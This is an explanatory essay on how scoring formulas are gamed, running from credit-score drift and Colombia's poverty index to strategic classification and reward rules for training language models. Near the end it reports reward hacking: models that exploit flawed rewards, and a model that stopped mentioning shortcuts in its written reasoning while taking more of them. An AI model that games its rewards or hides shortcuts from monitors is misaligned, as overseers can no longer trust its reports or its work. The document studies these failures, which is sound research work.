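Lenders routinely check whether the people they score still resemble the people they used to build the score. A common measure is the *population stability index*. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares each band's old share of borrowers, e, with its new share, a:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e).

Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 20, 50 and 30 percent of borrowers when the lender built the score, and now hold 15, 50 and 35 percent. The low band contributes (0.15 − 0.20) × ln(0.15 / 0.20) = 0.014. The middle band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes (0.35 − 0.30) × ln(0.35 / 0.30) = 0.008. The index is the sum, about 0.02. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable, and a value above 0.25 means action is needed.

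But the index contains no information about who defaulted. Suppose the original default rates in the three bands were 20, 8 and 2 percent. With the new shares, the lender expects the overall default rate to fall from 8.6 to 7.7 percent. If the default rate in every band has doubled, the actual figure is 15.4 percent and the index is still 0.02, though the score still ranks borrowers correctly. If the default rate has instead become 10 percent in every band, the score no longer separates borrowers by risk, and the index is still 0.02. The index also can't distinguish borrowers who reached the high band by paying off debts from borrowers who paid to be added to someone else's account.

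Credit scores in the subprime market moved in this misleading direction. The average score of borrowers in Rajan and colleagues' data rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. Even if that shift had been large enough to set off an alarm, it would have looked like an improvement.

A lender can compute the same index for other features, which helps somewhat. The share of loans with low rather than full documentation rose from 24.9 percent in 1997 to 44.0 percent in 2006, which gives an index of about 0.16, enough to prompt a closer look. But no single year's change gives more than about 0.02, so a lender needs to compare each year with a fixed starting point, because comparing it only with the year before would have shown nothing unusual.

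Comparing predicted with actual defaults in each band would show directly whether scores still predict default, but the full results arrive two years after the loan, whereas checking the income of a random sample of borrowers takes only weeks. Changes in the market can also serve as a warning. *Anticipating market model failure* (Whitmore, 2014) describes how mortgage lenders adapted to competition with new types of loan, weaker quality control and sometimes fraud, while the rating agencies had no competitive reason to update their models. The paper recommends that risk managers monitor competitive pressure, since it can be a sign, before defaults appear, that a model is about to fail.

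## Published and hidden scoring formulas in Colombia and Kenya

The MELD and Medicare formulas are public, while Fair Isaac keeps the exact points in its credit score secret. People's knowledge of each formula stayed much the same, so these cases don't show how much damage publication itself does. Cases from Colombia and Kenya provide better evidence. Colombia scored its citizens' poverty for more than three years before the government explained the formula to local officials. In Kenya, researchers paid people according to formulas that they showed to some participants and hid from others.

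### Colombia's poverty index

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households in poorer neighborhoods for SISBEN, a system that gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted average of answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education, family make-up, and income. Urban families qualified for subsidized health insurance if they scored 47 or less. The central government supplied the questionnaire and a computer program that calculated the scores, but each municipality decided when to interview households and processed the answers itself.

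Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examined the scores using records on about 18 million people. Up to 1997, families were about as common just above the cut-off of 47 as just below it. From 1998, the number of families dropped sharply at exactly that score. The paper's measure of this drop was never larger than 0.08 in the first four years, but it was 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001.

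The falsification must usually have been in the answers rather than the final scores, because Camacho and Conover mostly got the same scores when they recalculated them from the recorded answers. They found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Someone there had apparently found one set of answers that passed and reused it.

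The researchers tested several innocent explanations:

- The arithmetic of the formula might produce more scores just below 47 than just above. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
- The recession of 1999 made people poorer. But when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, the scores showed no jump at 47.
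- Municipalities might have reached their poorest areas last. The mix of municipalities and neighborhoods did not become noticeably poorer over time, and a poorer mix would not create a cliff at one particular score anyway.

The drop was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, though only in interviews from the six months before an election. This is consistent with mayors' parties trading eligibility for votes, but the result is based on only 132 observations.

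Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

The timing is good evidence that releasing the formula mattered, but at about the same time families were learning that they needed a low score to qualify, which made a low score a more valuable favor. Many had at first believed that an interview was enough, and local politicians held unusually many interviews before elections. Officials also had the scoring program from the beginning, so they could have found a passing set of answers by trial and error. The pamphlet probably saved them that effort. Because these officials also controlled the data, Colombia is a poor guide to what happens when a formula is public but someone independent keeps the records.

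In 2003 Colombia's government introduced a new questionnaire, a new formula that it kept secret, and limits on interviewing before elections. According to Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), preliminary evidence from 2007 shows that the new index reached the poor better. Since so much changed at once, secrecy alone can't explain the improvement. Households also kept gaming the interviews. Bottia and colleagues estimate that close to a fifth of the people with subsidized insurance got it through strategic answers, and that better-off households gained more from such answers. A family can guess that it should look poor without knowing the formula's weights. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey.

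### Choosing weights in anticipation of gaming

A designer can choose a formula that still works after people respond to it, instead of hiding the formula. Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. The designer tries to predict how people will spend effort or money changing their features to get a better result, then commits to a rule that takes this response into account. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. They also gave an efficient method for cases where the effort or money needed to change features follows certain patterns.

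A small example shows how anticipating the response changes the weights. Suppose a person's quality is

y = 2x₁ + x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Ordinary regression on honest data gives weights of 2 and 1. Now suppose that nobody can fake x₂, but x₁ is cheap to fake. If the rule gives x₁ a weight of w, each person raises x₁ by w × g, where g is that person's ability to game. Let g have a variance of 6 and be unrelated to quality. (This would be the case if half the people couldn't fake x₁ at all and the other half added 4.9 for each unit of weight.) The designer can subtract the average increase, because equal gaming does no harm to the ranking. With the weight on x₂ kept at 1, the expected squared error is

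error = (2 − w)² + 6w⁴.

The first term is the loss from underusing x₁, and the second is the loss from gaming. The second grows quickly with w because a larger weight makes people fake more and makes each faked unit count for more.

| Weight on x₁ | Correlation with quality, honest data | Correlation with quality, gamed data | Squared error, gamed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary regression) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 96 |
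| 1 (unit weights) | 0.95 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 (smallest error) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.63 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4 |

Ordinary regression gives the better predictor, x₁, twice as much weight as the other feature, but the best rule gives it half as much. Dropping x₁ entirely would discard useful information. Unit weights do almost as well as the fitted ones on data without gaming, as Dawes would expect, but their correlation with quality falls by half under gaming.

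Refitting the rule to new data makes its weights swing back and forth in this example. When x₁ has a weight of 2, people fake it so heavily that the next regression cuts its weight to 0.08. They then have little reason to fake it, so x₁ predicts well again and the following regression raises its weight to 1.93. The weight eventually alternates between about 0.09 and 1.91. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulated a similar case with three features, and the rule was still alternating after a thousand rounds. It predicted well on each round's training data but badly as soon as people responded to it.

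A weight that stays the same after refitting is still not the best one. At 0.61, regression on the gamed data gives 0.61 again, so a designer who only refits the rule would see no reason to change it. But *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, explains that responding more strongly to data increases manipulation, which makes the data less informative. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.61 therefore barely worsens the fit and makes the data more informative. The designer also has to commit to the lower weight, because regression on data gathered under a weight of 0.5 would give 0.8, and adopting that weight would bring back the gaming.

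Common methods for simplifying a formula can make it easier to game. LASSO, for example, is a form of regression that penalizes large weights and drops the features that add least to the prediction. Björkegren and colleagues point out that LASSO assumes behavior will stay the same, so in a case like this one it drops x₂ first and keeps the feature that people can fake.

An exception is a feature that is easier to change in good cases than in bad ones. Manipulation is then a sign of quality, so the feature may deserve more weight.

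### The experiment in Kenya

In Kenya, many people borrow small sums through apps that assess applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that collected similar data and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people for using their phones like a particular kind of person, such as a high earner or someone intelligent. An earlier version of their study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), used the same experiment.

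To design a rule that anticipates gaming, the researchers had to know how hard each behavior is to change. They began with weeks in which they paid people the same amount however they used their phones, to measure each person's normal behavior. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by d units costs a person ½cd², so each extra text or call is more trouble than the last. A person who receives b cents per unit gains bd − ½cd², which is largest at

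d = b / c.

We can therefore estimate c from how much people changed their behavior for a given payment. The c for sending texts was 0.035 and for making calls 0.48, so a payment of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts but only two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th.

For a rule with one feature, the last step is to choose the constant a and the weight b that make the average of

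(y − a − b × (x + b / c))²

as small as possible, where x is natural behavior and y is the payment the researchers would have made if they had known the person's true characteristics. In ordinary regression, the term b / c is missing. With several features, each gets its own response, and the researchers average over people's different abilities to game. They limited every rule to three features so that participants could read it on a small screen.

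These are the two rules for guessing whether someone has a high income, with weights in cents.

| Behavior | Cost of changing it (c) | Weight in the standard rule | Weight in the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The standard rule came from LASSO. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, and cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters.

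In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned which formula applied and whether people could see it. When the formula was hidden, people learned only the target and the reward; when it was shown, they also received it in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every ten calls, and could move sliders to see what different behavior would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). Once people had seen the formula for a target, they never faced the hidden version for that target.

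The next table gives the typical difference (root mean squared error), in dollars, between what people were paid and what their true characteristics would have earned them. It combines all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |
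| Formula shown, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The robust rule, when published, had an error 9.3 percent above that of the hidden standard rule. Changing the weights and features therefore avoided more than half of the increase in error from publication.

The size of these effects may not carry over to other rules, because the formulas were poor predictors to begin with. Regressions on phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage when the formulas were published ($3.48 against $3.68) could easily be due to chance. The model also greatly exaggerated how badly the standard rule would do, so it was more useful for choosing weights than for predicting performance.

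Each challenge lasted less than a week, and people who face the same formula for years may find easier ways to satisfy it. The researchers tried to allow for this by holding focus groups on the best ways to change each behavior and discussing these methods with participants when they joined. Even so, their cost estimates are based on what people did over a few months for a few dollars.

Few organizations could run such an experiment before publishing a formula, so Björkegren and colleagues also tried asking people. In the 2020 version, 177 respondents, from PhDs to online workers, predicted how Kenyans would react to each payment. Their predictions implied costs that were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. A survey with hypothetical questions, reported in the 2026 appendix, worked less well. It implied that calls were only 1.4 times as costly to change as texts,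 while the experiment had found a ratio of 14. Even so, the model predicted that a robust rule for income based on the survey would have an error of $3.64 when people could see the rule, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the survey-based rule brought no improvement.

### The case for secrecy

Hiding the formula worked fairly well in Kenya because people guessed badly. When they could not see the formula, 61 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the opposite direction to the one it rewarded. For instance, people trying to look rich seemed to send more texts and make fewer calls, although these changes were too small to be sure of. When people could see the formula, 75 percent of the changes went in the rewarded direction.

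However, the experiment gave people little chance to learn a hidden formula, since they received one payment a week and the target often changed. Someone with more time and more at stake can do much better. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's decisions for several months. The fraudster worked out the lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

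Simple formulas are especially easy to learn this way. A weighted sum of three known features has four unknown numbers, the three weights and the constant. Anyone who can choose the features freely and see the exact score can work out all four from four well-chosen trials. The search takes longer if they can see only whether an application passed, or if they don't know which of a thousand features count. But neither limit is much protection against thousands of attempts, which a language model makes in training.

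A secret formula is also risky if the designer relies on its secrecy. In the two-feature example, the ordinary weights have a squared error of zero if nobody games the rule and 96 once people know it. The best weights that anticipate gaming have errors of 2.25 and 2.63, respectively. The ordinary weights are therefore better only if the chance of discovery is below about 2.4 percent. In Kenya, the robust rule did at least as well as the standard one even when the formula was hidden, so the precaution caused no measurable loss there.

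In theory, hiding a scoring rule can make it more or less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error of a hidden rule minus that of a public one, when both are designed to withstand gaming. It gives a condition under which this difference is positive, meaning that the rule is more accurate when public. This can happen because the designer of a robust rule forecasts how people will respond to it, and people who have to guess the rule may respond differently. In Kenya the difference was negative, with the robust rule's error $0.42 lower when hidden than when public.

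Frankel and Kartik, however, point to models in which hiding information can improve what an observer learns about people. But those models hide information about people's actions rather than the rule used to judge them.

Secrecy can also be unfair, because some people can find out what a hidden rule rewards more easily than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a model in which people see only the features and scores of others, perhaps only of people similar to themselves. When one group sees fewer or less useful examples than another, the outcomes become unfair even though the same rule applies to everyone. For example, a borrower whose friends all have good credit can learn more from them than one whose friends have never had a loan.

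The other main drawback of secrecy is that it hinders people who would respond honestly. Some features are part of what the score is meant to measure, or help cause it. A student who studies to pass an exam usually learns something, and a borrower who pays on time becomes a better risk. Hiding the rule makes it harder for them to see what would help, and the wrong guesses in Kenya suggest that many would put their effort in the wrong place. The experiment couldn't measure this benefit of publication, because making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income. The model behind it also leaves out features that cause the outcome. The 23 and 9.3 percent losses therefore include the harm from publishing a formula but none of the possible benefits.

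Many firms argue that publishing their rules would make decisions worse, while European data protection law requires them to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Björkegren and colleagues suggest a way for a firm to estimate how much worse its decisions would be before it publishes a rule. The firm can measure how hard it is for people to change a large set of behaviors, including many that its formula ignores, without revealing which ones count. It can then estimate how well the best robust rule would perform if everyone knew it. In the 2025 figures, this method predicts that replacing a hidden standard rule with a public robust one would add $0.36 to the typical error, and the actual increase was $0.35.

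## Text-overlap formulas and answer checkers as rewards for language models

A language model in training receives a score for every answer it writes, and even a modest training run can involve hundreds of thousands of answers. The model therefore has far more chances to come across a flaw in a scoring rule than the people in the Kenyan experiment did.

The most compact rewards in use are fixed rules with no learned part. Some count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Others check only whether the final answer is right. A developer can read every line of such a rule, and it takes very little compute to run.

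### How training finds a loophole

*Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. The policy writes eight answers to the same question, picking each word partly at random so that the answers differ. The rule scores all eight, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. It then adjusts the policy to make answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

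Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every word in an answer receives the same credit, so training also strengthens habits that appear in correct answers but don't help make them correct. If all eight answers get the same score, the credits are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

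Suppose the policy uses a trick in 2 percent of its answers, and the trick always earns full marks while honest answers usually fail. A group of eight answers would contain the trick about 15 percent of the time. At that rate, it would appear in roughly 750 groups in a run over 5,000 questions. The actual number would be higher, because each success makes the policy more likely to use the trick again.

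Ye and colleagues also subtract a small penalty when the policy moves away from its starting model. This is a common way to limit optimization pressure, but it restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE and BLEU are formulas that compare a text with a *reference*, which is an answer that a person or another model has already written. Researchers introduced ROUGE to evaluate summaries and BLEU to evaluate translations. The simplest form of ROUGE, ROUGE-1, can be the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. BLEU works in the other direction. It takes the share of the answer's single words that appear in the reference (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄), and combines them:

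BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference.

Take the reference "the patient should take the tablets with food".

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
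|---|---|---|
| the patient should take the tablets without food | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| take your pills at mealtimes | 0.13 | 0 |
| food with tablets the take should patient the | 1.00 | 0 |
| the patient should take | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The first answer shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, along with 5 of its 7 word pairs, 4 of its 6 three-word sequences and 3 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. This answer has the highest BLEU score in the table, although it gives the opposite advice to the reference. The second answer is correct but scores close to zero. The third is nonsense but has a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

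Such failures are rare when researchers use the formulas to compare ordinary summaries, because ordinary summaries aren't scrambled copies of the reference. Other versions of ROUGE also account for word order. But ROUGE can be a weak measure even when nothing is being optimized against it. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares several methods of judging whether a source article supports a summary. One version of ROUGE has a correlation of only 0.13 with human judgments, while a neural network trained for the task reaches 0.59.

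### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a neural network to summarize news articles in three ways. The first was imitation, in which the network learns to predict each next word of a human-written summary. The second used ROUGE as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary partly at random and another by always choosing the likeliest word. If the random summary had the higher ROUGE score, training made it more likely. The third method combined the two:

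loss = γ × (ROUGE loss) + (1 − γ) × (imitation loss),

where training tries to make the loss small and γ sets the balance. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | CNN and Daily Mail articles | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 44.26 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 47.22 |
| Both | 39.87 | 47.03 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 scores on both sets of articles, but human raters found these summaries the least readable of the three. The mixed method produced more readable summaries than imitation did. This is a clear case of overoptimization, and changing the training objective was enough to cause it.

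Paulus and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They reasoned that ROUGE measures whether a summary contains the right words, while imitation measures how likely a human writer would be to put them in that order. Combining the two penalizes scrambled or repetitive text, even when it earns more ROUGE points. The combination scored 1.3 ROUGE points lower than ROUGE training alone on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 0.2 lower on those from the New York Times.

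Other researchers had the same problem. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left another team's scores out of a comparison because their summarizer, trained by reinforcement alone, produced summaries that were hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added a reward for entailment, a measure of whether one text logically follows from another, to the ROUGE reward. The combination scored higher than ROUGE alone, even on ROUGE-1. Gehrmann credits a later shift from formulas that count words to learned measures of meaning with greatly reducing the incentive to produce relevant words without fluent sentences. However, the learned measures are much harder to inspect than the formulas.

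### BLEU with better references

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU worked well for training a general assistant, although this history had made it look like a poor choice. They first tested how well BLEU predicts preferences, using about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five references written by language models, BLEU picked the users' preferred answer 74.2 percent of the time. Two strong learned reward models scored 76.7 and 77.6 percent, and always choosing the longer answer scored 65.1 percent.

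BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. With a single reference from one of the best models, it agreed more than 72 percent of the time. With one from a very small model, it agreed only 60.9 percent of the time, which is worse than judging by length. With references from one strong but wordy model, it agreed 69.5 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues suspect that a long reference leaves so many words unmatched that it obscures the difference between two short answers.

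They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained on the 5,000 instructions, out of a pool of 50,000, on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The next table gives the average result on four benchmarks graded by a language model.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Learned reward model | BLEU | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
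| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 | not tested |

BLEU came close to the learned reward model in two cases and slightly beat it in the third. BLEU can also score an answer up to 48 times faster. In two of three tests of factual accuracy, the larger Qwen model did better after training on BLEU than after training on the learned reward, and in the third it did about as well. Training on BLEU did not noticeably harm creative writing.

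A human evaluation was consistent with this result. Two co-authors of the paper, who had not seen any of the answers before, compared 120 pairs without knowing which model had written each answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of pairs, the other in 52.5 percent. Agreement between the two raters was only moderate.

Unlike in 2017, the policy was a large pretrained model that could already write fluent text, so it did not have to learn grammar from a reward that hardly measures it. BLEU also gives credit for runs of up to four words, so scrambled text earns no reward. The references, about half from language models and the rest from people, were also better than in 2017, and matching more of a good reference's facts and layout usually improves an answer.

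BLEU's formula is compact, but most of the knowledge in this reward is in the references. The formula's weights don't encode what makes an answer helpful. A developer can see exactly why an answer scored 0.18 by looking at the phrases it shares with the reference. This is a weaker kind of transparency than a checklist offers, because the shared phrases don't explain why the answer is good or bad.

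The optimization pressure was also mild. The policy trained on its 5,000 instructions once, with eight answers to each, for a total of 40,000 scored answers. Ye and colleagues' training runs used about 400,000 before accuracy levelled off. Chang and colleagues did not study how results change with longer training, so their finding supports BLEU as a reward for short runs from a good starting point, but doesn't establish that BLEU would stay valid under the kind of search that exposed ROUGE's weaknesses.

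### Checking the final answer

BLEU agreed poorly with the learned reward models on mathematics, probably because two correct solutions can be written quite differently. But unlike most writing tasks, a mathematics problem usually has a final answer that is a number or an expression, so a program can compare it with the correct one and ignore the wording. Programs can also test code by running it.

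The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). One rule rewarded a correct final answer, and another rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek's researchers avoided a learned reward model at this stage because they had found that a policy may exploit one during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to close the loopholes would also take more computing power and complicate the process. The researchers did use learned reward models for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer.

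An answer checker is a valid measure only of whether the answer is right. It doesn't measure how the policy got there, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound diagnosis. On a question with four options, a random guess gets full reward a quarter of the time, and a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer 90 percent of the time.

Rising accuracy does not prove that the policy learned anything from the checker. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models specialized in mathematics improved substantially when trained with random rewards. In the simplest form of the algorithm, the adjustments from random rewards should cancel out on average. According to Chang and colleagues' summary of this work, training drew out reasoning strategies that the Qwen models already had. Random rewards did not help Llama or OLMo models.

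Chang and colleagues ran the same test for BLEU (last column of the table above). Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by one point, while BLEU raised it by ten. On the smaller Qwen model, random rewards lowered the average by more than four points. Most of the gains from training with BLEU therefore came from the reward itself. Without such a control, a developer could mistake a useless reward for a good one, particularly when testing it on a single family of models.

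Training also strengthened a minor habit that the reward did not target. After training on BLEU, the two Qwen models began 27 and 52 percent of their answers with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1 percent of the references. Models trained with the learned reward model favored "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified slight habits from the models' earlier training. These openings do little harm here, but someone reading the formula would not have predicted them.

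### Adding penalties

A rule that ignores how the policy reached its answer can be supplemented with a second rule that checks the reasoning. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The policy had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its chosen letter between another. Earlier research had found that some models got around this format by stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others by reasoning outside that section.

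The new reward combined three parts:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × (answer penalty) − 0.3 × (structure penalty).

The structure penalty applied when too many words came before the reasoning section. The answer penalty applied when the reasoning closely resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A small neural network measured the resemblance, so part of this reward was learned. The correctness score was 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula does not specify a score for a right answer in the wrong format, one of the cases the penalties were meant to discourage.

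The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 other health questions.

| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, other questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
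| Llama, other questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly reduced violations in Qwen. Llama's results are mixed, and with 200 questions per test, all of its changes could be due to chance.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same detectors that set the penalties, so they would have missed a policy that learned to avoid the stock phrases while still skipping the reasoning. The results give little evidence on whether this happened, because models rarely stated the answer prematurely. In a comparison of different thresholds, they did so at most 1 percent of the time, with or without the penalties. Nearly all of the improvement, from 13 to 2 percent, came from shorter text before the reasoning section. This is a formatting gain and doesn't show that the reasoning got better.

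Fifteen people also compared the penalized Llama model's answers with the original's and chose the penalized model's more than five times as often. But the original had received no extra training, so the preference may be due as much to the training as to the penalties.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer checker also depends on the stored answers being correct. In MedCalc-Bench, a collection of about 11,000 questions, a language model must read a patient's case notes and calculate a medical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. For the answer key, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each case, and a separate program for each of 55 calculators then computed the answer from those facts. Other research teams have since used these answers to compute rewards.

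Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test questions with a newer language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They ran it five times on each question and flagged an answer only if the model marked it wrong in at least four runs. They flagged 279 answers, or 27 percent, across 40 of the 55 calculators.

They then had the newer model recalculate every score without seeing the original answer. At least four of five runs agreed on 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the old one by more than 5 percent, and for another 66 the new result was that the question had no valid answer. Together, these make up 32 percent of the 887 questions.

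The errors were of several kinds:

- GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin in one case, producing a value that is physically impossible.
- The program for the Glasgow Coma Scale added one item twice.
- One question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's was very low. Another asked for the fluid needs of a 1.1-kilogram cat, using a formula for humans.
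- Some questions had several defensible answers. US guidelines once multiplied large methadone doses by 12 to compare them with morphine, and now multiply by 4.7.

Three doctors independently calculated 50 of the most disputed scores without seeing the old or new answers. Their results matched the new answers in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. This supports the new answers where the two sets differ most, but it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate because the sample came from the worst disagreements.

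To find out whether the errors mattered in training, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B twice on the same 4,593 questions, changing only the answer key. A tenth of the reward was for giving the answer in a readable format, and the rest was for coming within 5 percent of the key. On the 887 test questions, the model trained on the new answers got 71.4 percent right, and the one trained on the old answers got 62.6 percent. The difference appeared in all nine combinations of training settings they tried.

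The new answers were also used to grade the test, so part of this gap depends on which answer key one accepts. Unanswerable questions may account for much of it. They make up 7.4 percent of the test, and the only correct response is to decline to answer. The old key had a number for every question, so it never rewarded declining. If the model trained on the new key got all of these questions right and the other model got none, they would explain 7.4 of the nearly nine points.

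The way GRPO assigns credit may explain why an answer key with errors in about a third of its entries did not do more damage. If a stored answer is wrong in some arbitrary way, probably none of the eight attempts will match it, so they all get the same score for correctness and the policy learns little from that question. A consistent error is worse. For example, a program that always adds one item twice rewards any attempt that makes the same mistake, on every question of that type, until the policy makes it routinely.

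The policy did what it was rewarded for, and no one was gaming the score. The case also differs from drift, except for the methadone guideline, which changed over time. The rule's transparency made the errors easier to find, since anyone could inspect the programs and repeat the calculations. But transparency helps only if someone inspects the rule, and the benchmark had been in use for about a year before this audit.

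### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers read the reasoning, often with the help of other models, to catch such behavior. But if training also scores the reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Google used an existing training run to estimate this effect.

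Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide, it would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

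The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. But in a comparable run where Google left the reasoning out of the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The result fits the idea of manipulation cost. A policy that gives up a shortcut can lose the reward for completing the task, but it loses almost nothing by leaving out a sentence about the shortcut, so training changed the sentence.

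## Medical checklists as rewards for language models

Many medical questions have no single right answer that a program could check. Someone who asks about chest pain needs to know which causes are likely and when to call an ambulance, and two good doctors might explain this differently. Developers increasingly train language models on such questions using a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria. Another language model, the *judge*, marks which criteria each answer meets.

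The reward is then a sum of the kind Dawes studied. A clerk could copy Dawes's features from a file, but here a neural network has to judge whether each feature is present. The reward can go wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters.

### From criteria to a reward

A doctor or a language model first writes the criteria for a question. The policy then writes several answers, often 16, and the judge gives each answer a 1 or a 0 on every criterion. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

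reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is the judge's verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. GRPO or a similar algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards.

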